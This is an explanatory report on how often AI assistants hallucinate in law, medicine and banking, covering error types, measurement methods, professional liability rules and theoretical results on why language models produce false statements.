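# Hallucination risk in AI assistants for law, medicine and banking

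## What hallucinations and vertical tools are, and how errors are counted

A hallucination is a statement that an AI system presents as fact but that is false or not supported by the source it cites. The term mostly applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Lawyers, doctors and banks now use assistants that run on these models to look up case law, answer clinical questions, write up consultations and explain loan terms. Professionals who rely on these assistants are responsible for the assistants' errors, so they need to know how often the assistants hallucinate. That rate is hard to establish because researchers and vendors define and count hallucinations differently.

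### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token that might come next, given the text so far. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The choice usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. The probabilities come from training on huge volumes of text and measure only how likely each token is to come next. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, a report from the MHRA, the UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, explains that this produces plausible output but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate.

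Training text doesn't label sentences as true or false. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), models learn things that follow a pattern well, such as spelling, but no amount of text about other pets will help them predict a particular pet's birthday. A legal citation has both patterned and arbitrary parts. Its rigid format (party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for the series of reports, a page, a year) appears many thousands of times in training text, but the particular numbers for an obscure case may appear once or never. A model can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation for a decision that no court ever gave. Good formatting suggests care in a human colleague's work, but it is no evidence that a model's citation is correct.

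Developers train models further after this first stage, partly to remove such errors, and many products also search a database before they answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual tests encourage these errors because they reward lucky guesses and give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

### Kinds of error

A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a source, a quotation, an event or a figure. Misgrounding means citing a real source for something it does not say. An omission leaves out a fact that the user needed. In a plain error of judgment, the facts and sources are right and the conclusion is poor. These are made-up examples of each:

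| | Law | Medicine | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A brief cites a decision that does not exist | A note records a chest examination that never took place | A summary of a company's accounts reports an acquisition that the accounts do not mention |
| Misgrounding | A memo cites a real case on police questioning as authority for a right to marry | An answer cites a real guideline for a dose that the guideline does not give | A chatbot cites the fee schedule for a waiver that is not in it |
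| Omission | A memo leaves out that the deadline to sue expires next week | An answer recommends a drug and leaves out that kidney disease rules it out | A loan summary leaves out the fee for early repayment |
| Error of judgment | An accurate account of the law ends in advice to refuse a settlement that most lawyers would take | An accurate list of findings ends in advice to wait where most doctors would order a scan | Accurate figures on a borrower end in too generous a credit rating |

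A lawyer can catch a fabricated case in a minute with a citator, a database that shows whether a decision exists and is still good law. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, consider misgrounding potentially more dangerous than an invented case, because to catch it the reader has to open the source, understand it, weigh its authority and compare it with the claim. They asked one legal research tool for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool returned a real, properly cited opinion that another judge had written.

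Many hallucinations are neither fabrication nor misgrounding. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) includes false answers that are not made up from scratch, such as one that names Sundar Pichai where the source discusses Satya Nadella, and one that reports rising revenue where the source reports falling revenue.

Omission is the most disputed category. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, lists consequential omission as a type of hallucination because leaving out a contraindication (a reason not to give a drug) may do as much harm as inventing a fact. That point about harm is fair, but there is still a good reason to count the two separately. Developers can often reduce hallucinations by making a tool answer less, which increases omissions, and a single combined figure would hide this trade-off. Participants in the MHRA workshop compared it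 to the trade-off in a diagnostic test between missing disease and raising false alarms.

Identifying omissions also requires judgment. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI documentation tools, points out that someone has to decide what a clinical record can safely leave out. Two competent doctors may well disagree about that, but they will seldom disagree about whether an examination took place. Some medical authors go further and count errors of judgment as hallucinations. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* quotes a definition that covers any misleading medical information that could harm decisions or patients, and interprets it to include biased conclusions and faulty reasoning. A definition this broad is useful for listing dangers but awkward for calculating a rate, because graders then have to agree on what good reasoning would have been.

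### What a vertical tool adds

A general-purpose model is a language model that its developer sells for any use, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini. A vertical tool is an AI product for one profession. It is usually built on a general-purpose model, to which the vendor adds sources, checks and limits. Vendors mostly add sources through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and the model answers from the results. A check might run each citation through a citator. Limits include abstention, where the tool declines to answer because the evidence or its confidence is too weak, and sign-off, where a named professional must approve an output before it takes effect.

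Legal research and drafting tools answer legal questions with citations, or write memos, contracts and briefs. Magesh and colleagues describe LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI as a chatbot with access to the company's whole collection of cases, codes and treatises. Ask Practical Law AI, from its competitor Thomson Reuters, draws on a much smaller library of practical guidance that the company's staff lawyers write and maintain.

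Clinical question-answering tools do something similar for doctors. The MHRA report describes AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, which searches guidance from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and selected entries from the British National Formulary, a standard reference on medicines. It cites the documents it uses and withholds an answer if it finds nothing relevant.

AI scribes write up consultations by recording the conversation, transcribing it and generating a summary from the transcript, according to NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. Some also draft referral letters, assign clinical codes, fill in the patient's record or suggest follow-up. The guidance lists missing and incorrect information as hazards, and tells organisations to ensure that users review and approve the output before any further action.

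Bank assistants serve either staff, for instance by summarising long financial reports, or customers, who ask a chatbot questions. In a customer chat, the fourth question ("and if I repay it early?") may make sense only in light of the first three, so an answer can be wrong because it contradicts something earlier in the conversation. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) aims to capture this added difficulty using Korean financial documents.

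What counts as a hallucination depends on the type of tool. A legal research answer has to match the law in force, a loan answer has to match the bank's own terms, and an AI scribe's note has to match the conversation in the room. If a scribe adds that an asthmatic patient carries an inhaler when nobody mentioned one, that is a hallucination, even though it may well be true. Computer scientists call this a failure of faithfulness, because the output departs from the material the model received. They call a conflict with the real world a failure of factuality. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) finds several overlapping versions of this distinction in use and no agreed framework.

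### Two ways to count

Suppose a bank employee asks an assistant about a customer's mortgage, and the answer makes ten claims:

1. The mortgage has a fixed rate for five years.
2. It began in March 2024.
3. The rate is 4.1%.
4. The outstanding balance is $250,000.
5. The fixed period ends in March 2029.
6. The customer may repay up to 10% of the balance each year without a fee.
7. Full repayment before the fixed period ends carries a fee.
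8. The fee is 1% of the balance.
9. The fee does not apply if the customer moves the loan to a new home.
10. The customer must give 30 days' notice.

The loan agreement actually sets the fee at 3%, so one of the answer's ten factual statements is hallucinated and the other nine are correct. The claim-level rate, the share of individual factual statements that are hallucinated, is therefore 10%. The answer-level rate, the share of answers with at least one hallucinated statement, is 100%, because the only answer here contains one. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, describe the claim-level rate as measuring the density of hallucinations and the answer-level rate as measuring their frequency. A vendor who quotes the claim-level rate and a critic who quotes the answer-level rate can both be right about the same tool.

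Now suppose the agreement says nothing about notice, so claim 10 is neither supported nor contradicted. Das and colleagues' ordinary measure would count two hallucinated claims, or 20%. Their strict version, which counts only claims the evidence contradicts, would stay at 10%.

The claim-level error rate depends on how an answer is divided into claims. Das and colleagues define a claim as the smallest factual statement that someone can check independently. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, instead count sentences in clinical notes, and one sentence may contain several facts. Splitting the correct parts of an answer into more claims lowers the claim-level rate but does not change the answer-level rate.

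Neither rate measures omissions. If the agreement waives the fee in the last three months of the fixed period and the answer leaves that out, both rates stay the same. Asgari and colleagues count omissions separately, by checking which clinically relevant sentences of the consultation transcript are missing from the note. Their hallucination rate is a share of note sentences and their omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, so the two shouldn't be added.

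The rates also don't measure how serious each error is. A customer who expects a $2,500 fee and pays $7,500 has good reason to complain, while a wrong start date might not bother anyone. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment, and minor otherwise.

### Why published rates rarely compare

Whether the mortgage answer counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. Magesh and colleagues treat a response as hallucinated if it contains any factual inaccuracy or misgrounds a key proposition, so one wrong fee is enough. *HalluScore* (2026), a general question-answering test, has its graders label an otherwise sound answer "no hallucination" even if part of it is inaccurate, and record the faulty passage, so the mortgage answer might well pass. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counts dropping a qualifier from a financial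 summary as a hallucination, which others would classify as an omission.

Vendors also use "hallucination" to mean different things. Magesh and colleagues found that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use it only for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another used it for plausible responses that are completely false. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which Magesh and colleagues read as true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents, regardless of what those documents say.

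The choice of questions matters at least as much. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on an August model update, gives claim-level and answer-level figures for three sets of prompts, one of them made up of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. OpenAI picked the prompts because its models were likely to fail on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and warns readers not to take the result as a rate for ordinary use. A vendor that tested its product on routine questions would get a much lower error rate from the same model.

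Refusals cause the most confusion. Suppose a tool receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30, although its documents contained the answer to 20 of those. Magesh and colleagues would class the refusals as "incomplete" and put the hallucination rate at 10%. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, would put it at 25%, because it divides wrong answers by the total of wrong answers and refusals. Cho and colleagues would also count the 20 refusals where the answer was available as hallucinations, while the MHRA report would call them omissions.

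| Method | Calculation | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of all questions | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Wrong answers out of questions answered | 10 of 70 | 14% |
| Wrong answers out of all responses that are not correct | 10 of 40 | 25% |
| Wrong answers and wrongful refusals out of all questions | 30 of 100 | 30% |

The third method can give a tool a higher rate after it improves. If the tool learned to answer those 20 questions correctly and still got 10 wrong, its rate would rise from 25% to 50%. The rate is useful for seeing what a model does when it lacks the right answer, but a law firm that read it as the share of answers that are wrong would be badly misled.

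The graders also differ. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors review each note and a senior clinician settle disagreements. OpenAI uses a language model with web access. *From Tokens to Semantics* combines two verdicts from a language model and counts a hallucination if either verdict reports one, which can raise the count but not lower it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Statutes, court rules and regulators' guidance show what a lawyer, doctor or bank must do and who is responsible for an error, but not whether anyone complies. Theory can prove that certain errors must occur, or need not, under given assumptions, but it cannot provide an error rate for any product. Vendors' design documents describe the checks inside a tool but do not establish how well those checks work.

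Tests come closest to measuring an error rate. Researchers put a fixed set of questions to a tool and grade the answers. The resulting figure applies to that version of the tool and those questions, and it soon goes out of date because vendors change their products often. It also doesn't account for errors a professional might have caught. Experiments can include professionals. If researchers randomly choose which of them receive flawed AI advice and which receive sound advice or none, they can attribute a difference in the decisions to the advice. Such experiments can reveal automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. However, the participants know they are in a study, and usually no real client or patient is at risk.

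Court records and incident reports prove that professionals have missed errors in real work. They include only the errors that somebody noticed, and they seldom show how much AI-assisted work was free of problems, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate. An audit that checks every document in a random sample can provide a rate, but only for the organisation and period it covers. Surveys can cover habits that leave no record, such as whether a doctor rereads an AI-drafted note before signing it, but they depend on what people are willing to report, and few doctors will readily admit to signing a note unread.

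## What the rules of law, medicine and banking require

The main rules for lawyers, doctors and banks hold a person or firm responsible for each brief, treatment or loan decision, whatever tools that person or firm used. The rules set no maximum error rate for AI, such as a limit on the share of citations a chatbot may invent or the number of false sentences in a patient's notes.

Even a low error rate is a serious problem under that arrangement. Suppose a law firm files 1,000 briefs a year, and its AI tool puts an invented case into 1% of its drafts. If nobody catches the invented cases, about ten briefs will each expose a lawyer to punishment, and the accuracy of the other 990 will be no defense. The firm may still use the tool, because the duty applies to the brief it files, not the draft. But nobody knows in advance which drafts are faulty, so the lawyers have to check all 1,000. Professionals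 therefore want tools that almost never hallucinate, both because they are liable for the errors they miss and because checking uses up the time the tool should save.

### Lawyers

In US federal civil cases, the duty comes from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which was last amended in 2007, long before chatbots could write legal briefs. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 11*, at least one lawyer must sign every paper submitted to the court. Whoever presents the paper certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will.

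The signer certifies this only to the best of their knowledge, "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who pastes in a chatbot's citations without reading the cases has made no inquiry, but one who looks up and reads every case may well have complied even if they misunderstand one.

Rule 11 also limits sanctions. An opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the motion on the lawyer, who normally has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper. Judges who notice the problem themselves can skip that step and order the lawyer to explain. A sanction must be no harsher than needed to deter a repeat. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, the law firm shares responsibility for violations by its partners, associates and employees.

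Lawyers also have duties under professional conduct rules. The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules most states have adopted in some form, applied them to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024). The duty of competence requires lawyers to understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it. The duty of candour forbids false statements to a court and requires lawyers to correct any they have already made. The duty of supervision makes managers responsible for setting policies and training staff.

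The opinion is advisory, and it lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts does not always have to reread the whole set after the tool summarises it. This comes close to accepting a known error rate, but only for work inside the firm. The ABA expects lawyers to check the citations and arguments they submit to a court.

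Buying a tool built for a specific profession doesn't transfer these duties to the vendor. In United States v. Farris, a 2026 federal appeal, the unchecked errors came from CoCounsel, a tool built for legal work, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*.

Florida now requires more than Rule 11 does. Anyone who signs a court filing there also represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", a requirement the Supreme Court of Florida added in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026). The change took effect on June 15, 2026, and covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers.

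An older line in the same rule asks signers to vouch for "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge. The new line has no such qualifier. Under a literal reading, a careful lawyer who trusts a faulty citator has still made a false representation. Judges have some discretion and may impose sanctions, from a reprimand to dismissal of the case, after giving the signer a hearing. The new line is probably the closest any of these rules comes to requiring zero errors, but it applies to only one kind of statement. It may not cover misgrounding. If a brief gives the right name and page number for a real case but misstates what the court decided, the citation is arguably accurate, although the argument would probably fail the older test of good grounds.

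Several local courts in Florida had required filers to disclose AI use, with requirements that varied from court to court. The Florida Supreme Court replaced them with a new line in the rules that makes filers responsible for the finished filing and doesn't mention artificial intelligence. It also barred local courts from reintroducing disclosure requirements. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) treats the amendment as a sign of how burdensome checking citations has become for court staff.

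New York's Unified Court System similarly advises against requiring anyone to disclose AI use in court papers. Its *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), in force since June 1, permits such use and explains that the same duties apply whether or not AI is used. Judges may adopt the order's model rule, under which a signature certifies that the signer has carefully reviewed the paper and that it contains no fabricated or fictitious content. A lawyer could break that rule by not reviewing the paper carefully, or by reviewing it and missing fabricated content. Sawicki (2026) reported in April, in *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations*, that a Connecticut committee had proposed a verification rule under which AI-related citation errors could end a case.

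In England and Wales, the leading statement is the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if a trainee had done the research without AI. The judges also told managing partners and heads of chambers (the leaders of barristers' offices) to take practical measures to make sure everyone complies, and warned that courts would ask about those measures in future cases.

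In England, the penalty for citing false material depends partly on what the lawyer knew. A lawyer is in contempt of court, which can bring two years in prison, only if they knew the material was false or didn't honestly believe it was true. Carelessness isn't contempt, but a court can order a careless lawyer to pay the costs the error caused. The High Court has said that false citations will probably justify reporting the lawyer to a regulator, and that public criticism alone will rarely be enough.

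The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, recommended in October 2026 that lawyers should remain responsible in this way without having to declare their use of AI. It also rejected a general requirement to name the tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. It proposed stricter rules for witnesses. A witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not generated or influenced the substance of their statement, and an expert would have to disclose any such use. The rule for witnesses of fact is meant to keep evidence in their own words, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use" to court* (2026). Treating witnesses more strictly is sensible because an opponent can look up a case that a lawyer cites but has no database for checking what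 a witness remembers.

### Doctors

A doctor who relies on a hallucination can be sued, mainly for negligence. US states generally require a doctor to give the care that a reasonably competent doctor in the same field would give in the same circumstances. The patient must prove that the doctor fell short of this standard and that the failure caused an injury. A doctor who follows an AI tool's unusual dose without looking it up could easily fall short. If the doctor is liable, a hospital that employs the doctor usually will be too. The patient might also sue the tool's vendor, but that claim is harder because US courts have been slow to treat software as a product.

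This standard gives doctors an incentive to use AI cautiously. If a tool recommends what most competent doctors would do anyway, following it carries little legal risk. If it recommends something unusual, a doctor who follows it bears the legal risk of being wrong, even if the tool is right more often than doctors are. The standard could change as practice changes. Once most doctors use a tool to look for drug interactions, a doctor who doesn't may have to justify that decision.

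Negligence law deals with the doctor's conduct. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with the tool, if the tool counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some clinical decision support software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines.
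3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition matters most for hallucinations. In its guidance on clinical decision support software, revised in January 2026, the FDA says that to review a recommendation independently, clinicians need to know what the software is for and which patients it suits. They also need a plain account of how it reaches its recommendations, the data behind it and how the developer tested it. For each patient, they need to see which information the software used and whether anything important was missing. The FDA doesn't consider the condition met when a decision is too urgent for the clinician to review anything.

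A chatbot that answers from clinical guidelines and links to them gives a doctor something to review. But the links don't show how the language model got from the guideline to the answer, so the doctor can catch misgrounding only by reading the guideline. The exemption requires that a doctor be able to do this, but not that the doctor actually do it. For exempt software, the clinician's own check replaces the FDA's, and the tool can reach a clinic without any regulator having tested its accuracy.

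British law also judges doctors by professional practice. Under the Bolam test, named after a 1957 case, doctors aren't negligent if they act as a responsible body of doctors would, although a judge may reject a practice that has no logical basis. *Good medical practice*, published by the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the UK, requires clear and accurate records whether or not a patient is harmed. If an AI scribe adds an examination that never took place and the doctor signs the note, the record is inaccurate. That helps to explain why NHS England wants users to review and approve a scribe's output before it is used. The MHRA regulates the software itself if its purpose is medical.

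### Banks

Years before chatbots, bank supervisors wrote detailed expectations about errors in statistical models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on these models in 2011 (the Federal Reserve's version is SR 11-7). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

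The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how the earlier guidance worked. Banks reviewed every model at least once a year. People independent enough to be critical tested each model, and the guidance suggested linking their pay to the quality of that work. The board or its delegates approved the bank's policies annually and received the internal auditors' findings. If a bank bought a model, it had to get evidence from the vendor about how the model was developed, validate the model independently and have a plan in case the vendor failed to deliver.

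All of this assumes that models will make errors. If a model gives a borrower a 3% chance of default and the borrower defaults, the model hasn't necessarily failed. The bank compares thousands of such estimates with what happened and decides whether the model is good enough for its purpose. This method doesn't suit hallucinations well, because a chatbot that tells a customer the wrong repayment fee has made a false statement even if it answers other customers correctly. It is also doubtful whether the 2011 guidance covered such a chatbot, since its definition of a model required a quantitative output.

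On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced the guidance with a looser version, SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks in several steps) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving." It still covers conventional credit-scoring models, but not an assistant that uses a language model to explain loans.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
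|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods, broadly defined | Complex quantitative methods; simple arithmetic and fixed rules excluded |
| Which banks | No size threshold, though the FDIC later added one of $1 billion | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| How often to review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Vendors' models | Vendor evidence, independent validation and a contingency plan | Understanding the model and monitoring its results |
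| If a bank departs from it | Unclear | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The excluded tools are still regulated. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* quotes the passage in SR 26-2 that leaves banks to choose controls for these tools through their ordinary risk management. Sullivan & Cromwell note that supervisors can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The article argues that banks can hardly validate generative tools fully before using them, because vendors keep updating the models and staff keep finding new uses. If that is right, banks have to rely more on monitoring answers after launch, when customers may already have seen them.

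In April the agencies also planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general wanted Congress to have the guidance cover agentic AI, which suggests that the agencies had not added it by late September.

By June, examiners were asking banks about AI during routine inspections, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). The OCC's (2026) framework for federal examiners covers what the agency calls "Super Intelligence" in credit decisions, customer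 service and other business, and includes human-in-the-loop controls, vendor risk, testing and "model risk management extensions". Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Six people told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that by October banking regulators were stepping up their efforts further.

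Consumer law applies to each statement a bank makes, regardless of the guidance on models. US law forbids banks to deceive customers, and a misleading statement can break that law even if it was unintentional. A lender that refuses credit must also give the applicant the specific reasons or explain how to get them. If an assistant invents a plausible reason, the lender has broken that duty even if the refusal was sound.

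Brokerage firms have their own rules from FINRA, the industry body that oversees them. Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed to keep it within the law. Rule 2210 forbids false or misleading communications and requires a qualified supervisor to approve, before use, most material that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (2024), FINRA reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI, whether a firm builds the tool or buys it. Advance approval works for a brochure but is awkward for a chatbot that writes a new answer to every question, unless the firm limits it to answers a supervisor has already approved.

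Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank has a defined area of responsibility. If the bank breaks a regulator's rule in that area, the regulator can penalise the bank. It can also penalise the manager personally if it shows that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers all three professions and regulates systems according to their use. As adopted in 2024, its high-risk category includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, systems that courts use to research and apply the law, and AI in many medical devices. An AI research assistant for a private law firm generally falls outside that category, as does a bank chatbot that only explains fees.

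Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a number, and the provider must state the system's level in the instructions. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to competent, trained people.

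These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### Who answers, and when

| | Law | Medicine | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | The lawyer who signs, and usually the firm | The clinician, and often the employer | The bank or brokerage; in the UK sometimes a senior manager too |
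| To whom | The court, a professional regulator and the client | The patient and a licensing body | Supervisors and customers |
| Checks before harm | The signer reviews the paper before filing | The clinician reviews the output; regulators assess some tools | The firm tests and monitors tools; supervisors approve some communications |
| Consequences afterwards | Sanctions, even if the false citation misled nobody | Damages if the patient proves injury; discipline without it | Enforcement or compensation; examiners can step in before any loss |

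Courts can punish a lawyer for citing an invented case even if the judge spots it at once. They treat the false filing itself as the wrong because it wastes their time and they depend on what lawyers tell them. In medicine, a patient can't win damages for a hallucinated dose that a pharmacist caught. Some medical rules, such as the duty to keep accurate records, apply before anyone is hurt, but a single false sentence seldom reaches a licensing body.

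The tolerance for error also depends on whether a person or an organisation is held responsible. A lawyer or doctor can lose a licence over one bad case, whereas a bank can set money aside for refunds and accept a small number of wrong answers until supervisors or courts object. The pressure for near-zero error is therefore greatest where an individual signs something that others will rely on, such as a brief or a clinical note. It is weaker for an internal summary that a bank analyst will check against the accounts.

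### Reasonable care and human error

The law usually requires professionals to take reasonable care, not to be perfect, and for the most part this remains true when they use AI. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, the standard in negligence law is what a competent doctor would have done, and FINRA requires reasonably designed supervision. Florida's new line and New York's model rule are the exceptions, though under both the judge decides whether to punish.

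*When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions* (Bobb, 2026) describes two federal appeals in 2026 in which the courts did not require bad faith before imposing sanctions for AI errors. One court removed the lawyer from the case and withheld his fees. The other only admonished the lawyer because the errors were few and did not affect the merits, and the lawyer sincerely accepted responsibility.

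Reasonable care is still a strict standard when checking is easy. A citator exposes fabricated cases so quickly that leaving one in a brief is strong evidence that nobody checked. A careful reader can miss subtle misgrounding, but a lawyer can catch a false quotation from a real case more easily, by searching the judgment for the words. So it seems fair that one of the two appeals courts, as Bobb reports, refused to treat errors about real cases as less serious than invented cases.

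A lawyer who misunderstands a rule gets it wrong in their own cases, but an AI tool with the same error may give every firm that uses it the same wrong answer in the same week. That is a good reason to test the tool as well as discipline its users. Device regulators and bank supervisors can test tools far more readily than a judge reading one brief can.

The objection is stronger as a criticism of how the rules measure success. Suppose a hospital's doctors make 100 serious errors in their notes each year, and an AI scribe with careful review reduces the total to 60. Patients are safer, but the doctors remain answerable for all 60, including some errors they would never have made by hand. A malpractice court will ask whether the doctor handled the note in question with reasonable care, and no one will sue over the 40 errors that no longer happen. The American Banker article similarly says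 that banks must weigh the risk of using a model against the risk of going without one. Supervisors can consider that comparison when they assess a whole bank, but a judge dealing with a fabricated citation has little reason to.

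## Whether the error rate can reach zero, and how low it has to be

An AI tool can have a hallucination rate of zero if it declines to answer often enough, but a tool that always replied "I don't know" would be useless. Law firms, hospitals and banks need to know how many useful answers a tool must withhold to avoid errors, and how many errors are acceptable in their work.

### Why training alone produces errors

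*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves the best-known theorem on the subject. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, in the theorem's sense, if it generates pieces of information about as often as they appear in ordinary text. The first stage of training pushes models towards calibration because it rewards them for predicting text well.

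Kalai and Vempala use the example of posts about what someone ate for lunch, where and why. Many such facts appear in only one post. New posts will keep describing lunches that aren't in the training text, so a model that predicts text well has to assign them some probability. The training text doesn't show which of these lunches really happened, so the model spreads that probability over all the plausible combinations of person, sandwich and café, nearly all of which are false. When the model generates text, it therefore produces made-up lunches about as often as real posts describe new ones.

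Researchers can estimate that frequency from the training text, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing: they take the share of facts that appear exactly once. If half the lunches appear once, about half of the next batch will be new, and a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it describes. With a probability of at least 99%, the theorem guarantees that:

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − two small terms

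One of the small terms shrinks as the ratio of plausible falsehoods to facts grows. The other is 7/√n, where n is the number of training documents. With 10 million documents, it is about 0.2 percentage points.

The proof assumes favourable conditions, in which every training document is true, contains at most one such fact and is drawn at random from a world that doesn't change, and nobody asks the model a question. It also assumes that the unmentioned facts are similar enough in probability that no single one is an obvious guess. Real training text contains falsehoods and real users ask odd questions, so actual error rates could well be higher.

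However, the theorem doesn't explain errors on much of what professionals ask about. It gives no reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear repeatedly in the training text or follow from rules, such as those of arithmetic. Kalai and Vempala expect most references to published articles to appear several times, so they see no statistical need for a model to invent them. They suggest that invented references have other causes, such as a model's limited capacity. The same should be true of well-known court decisions. The theorem therefore does little to excuse a tool that invents citations, unless the question concerns a decision so obscure that it appears only once in the training text.

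The theorem also doesn't cover errors about a document given to the model, such as the transcript behind a clinical note or the judgment behind a legal answer. Kalai and Vempala point out that if software can check statements against the source, it can filter out those that fail. *Closing the Loop*, a 2026 article on legal AI, similarly argues that "generation can be probabilistic as long as verification is deterministic", as when a proof checker accepts or rejects a machine's mathematical proof.

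A citator comes close to that standard when it only has to check whether a case exists. But lawyers and judges often disagree about whether a case supports an argument, and no program can settle that with certainty. The comparison with mathematics is weakest there, so a perfect filter is much more plausible for fabrication than for misgrounding.

### Why models guess

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to models that answer questions and can decline to answer. They started from a simpler task, binary classification, in which each statement is labeled valid or invalid. Any language model can be used for this task by labeling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff. If a model rarely generated errors, its labels would be mostly right. So when nothing in the training text separates true statements from false ones, the labels are bound to be wrong,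 and the model must generate errors too.

Half the statements in this exercise are valid and half are errors. Apart from miscalibration and another small term, the result is:

share of generated responses that are errors ≥ 2 × share of statements labelled wrongly

A model that mislabels 5% of statements will therefore make errors in at least about 10% of its responses. The older theorem follows as a special case. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

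Some errors are easier to fix. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one. The number of Ds in a word is not an arbitrary fact, so a better model can get it right.

These lower limits apply to base models, which have been through only the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem doesn't rule this out because the system is badly calibrated, since it is not designed to predict ordinary text. That would matter little to a lawyer who wants to know a filing deadline, but the system can answer only a narrow range of questions. Other theorists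 cited in the paper proved a related trade-off for broad classes of languages. A model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

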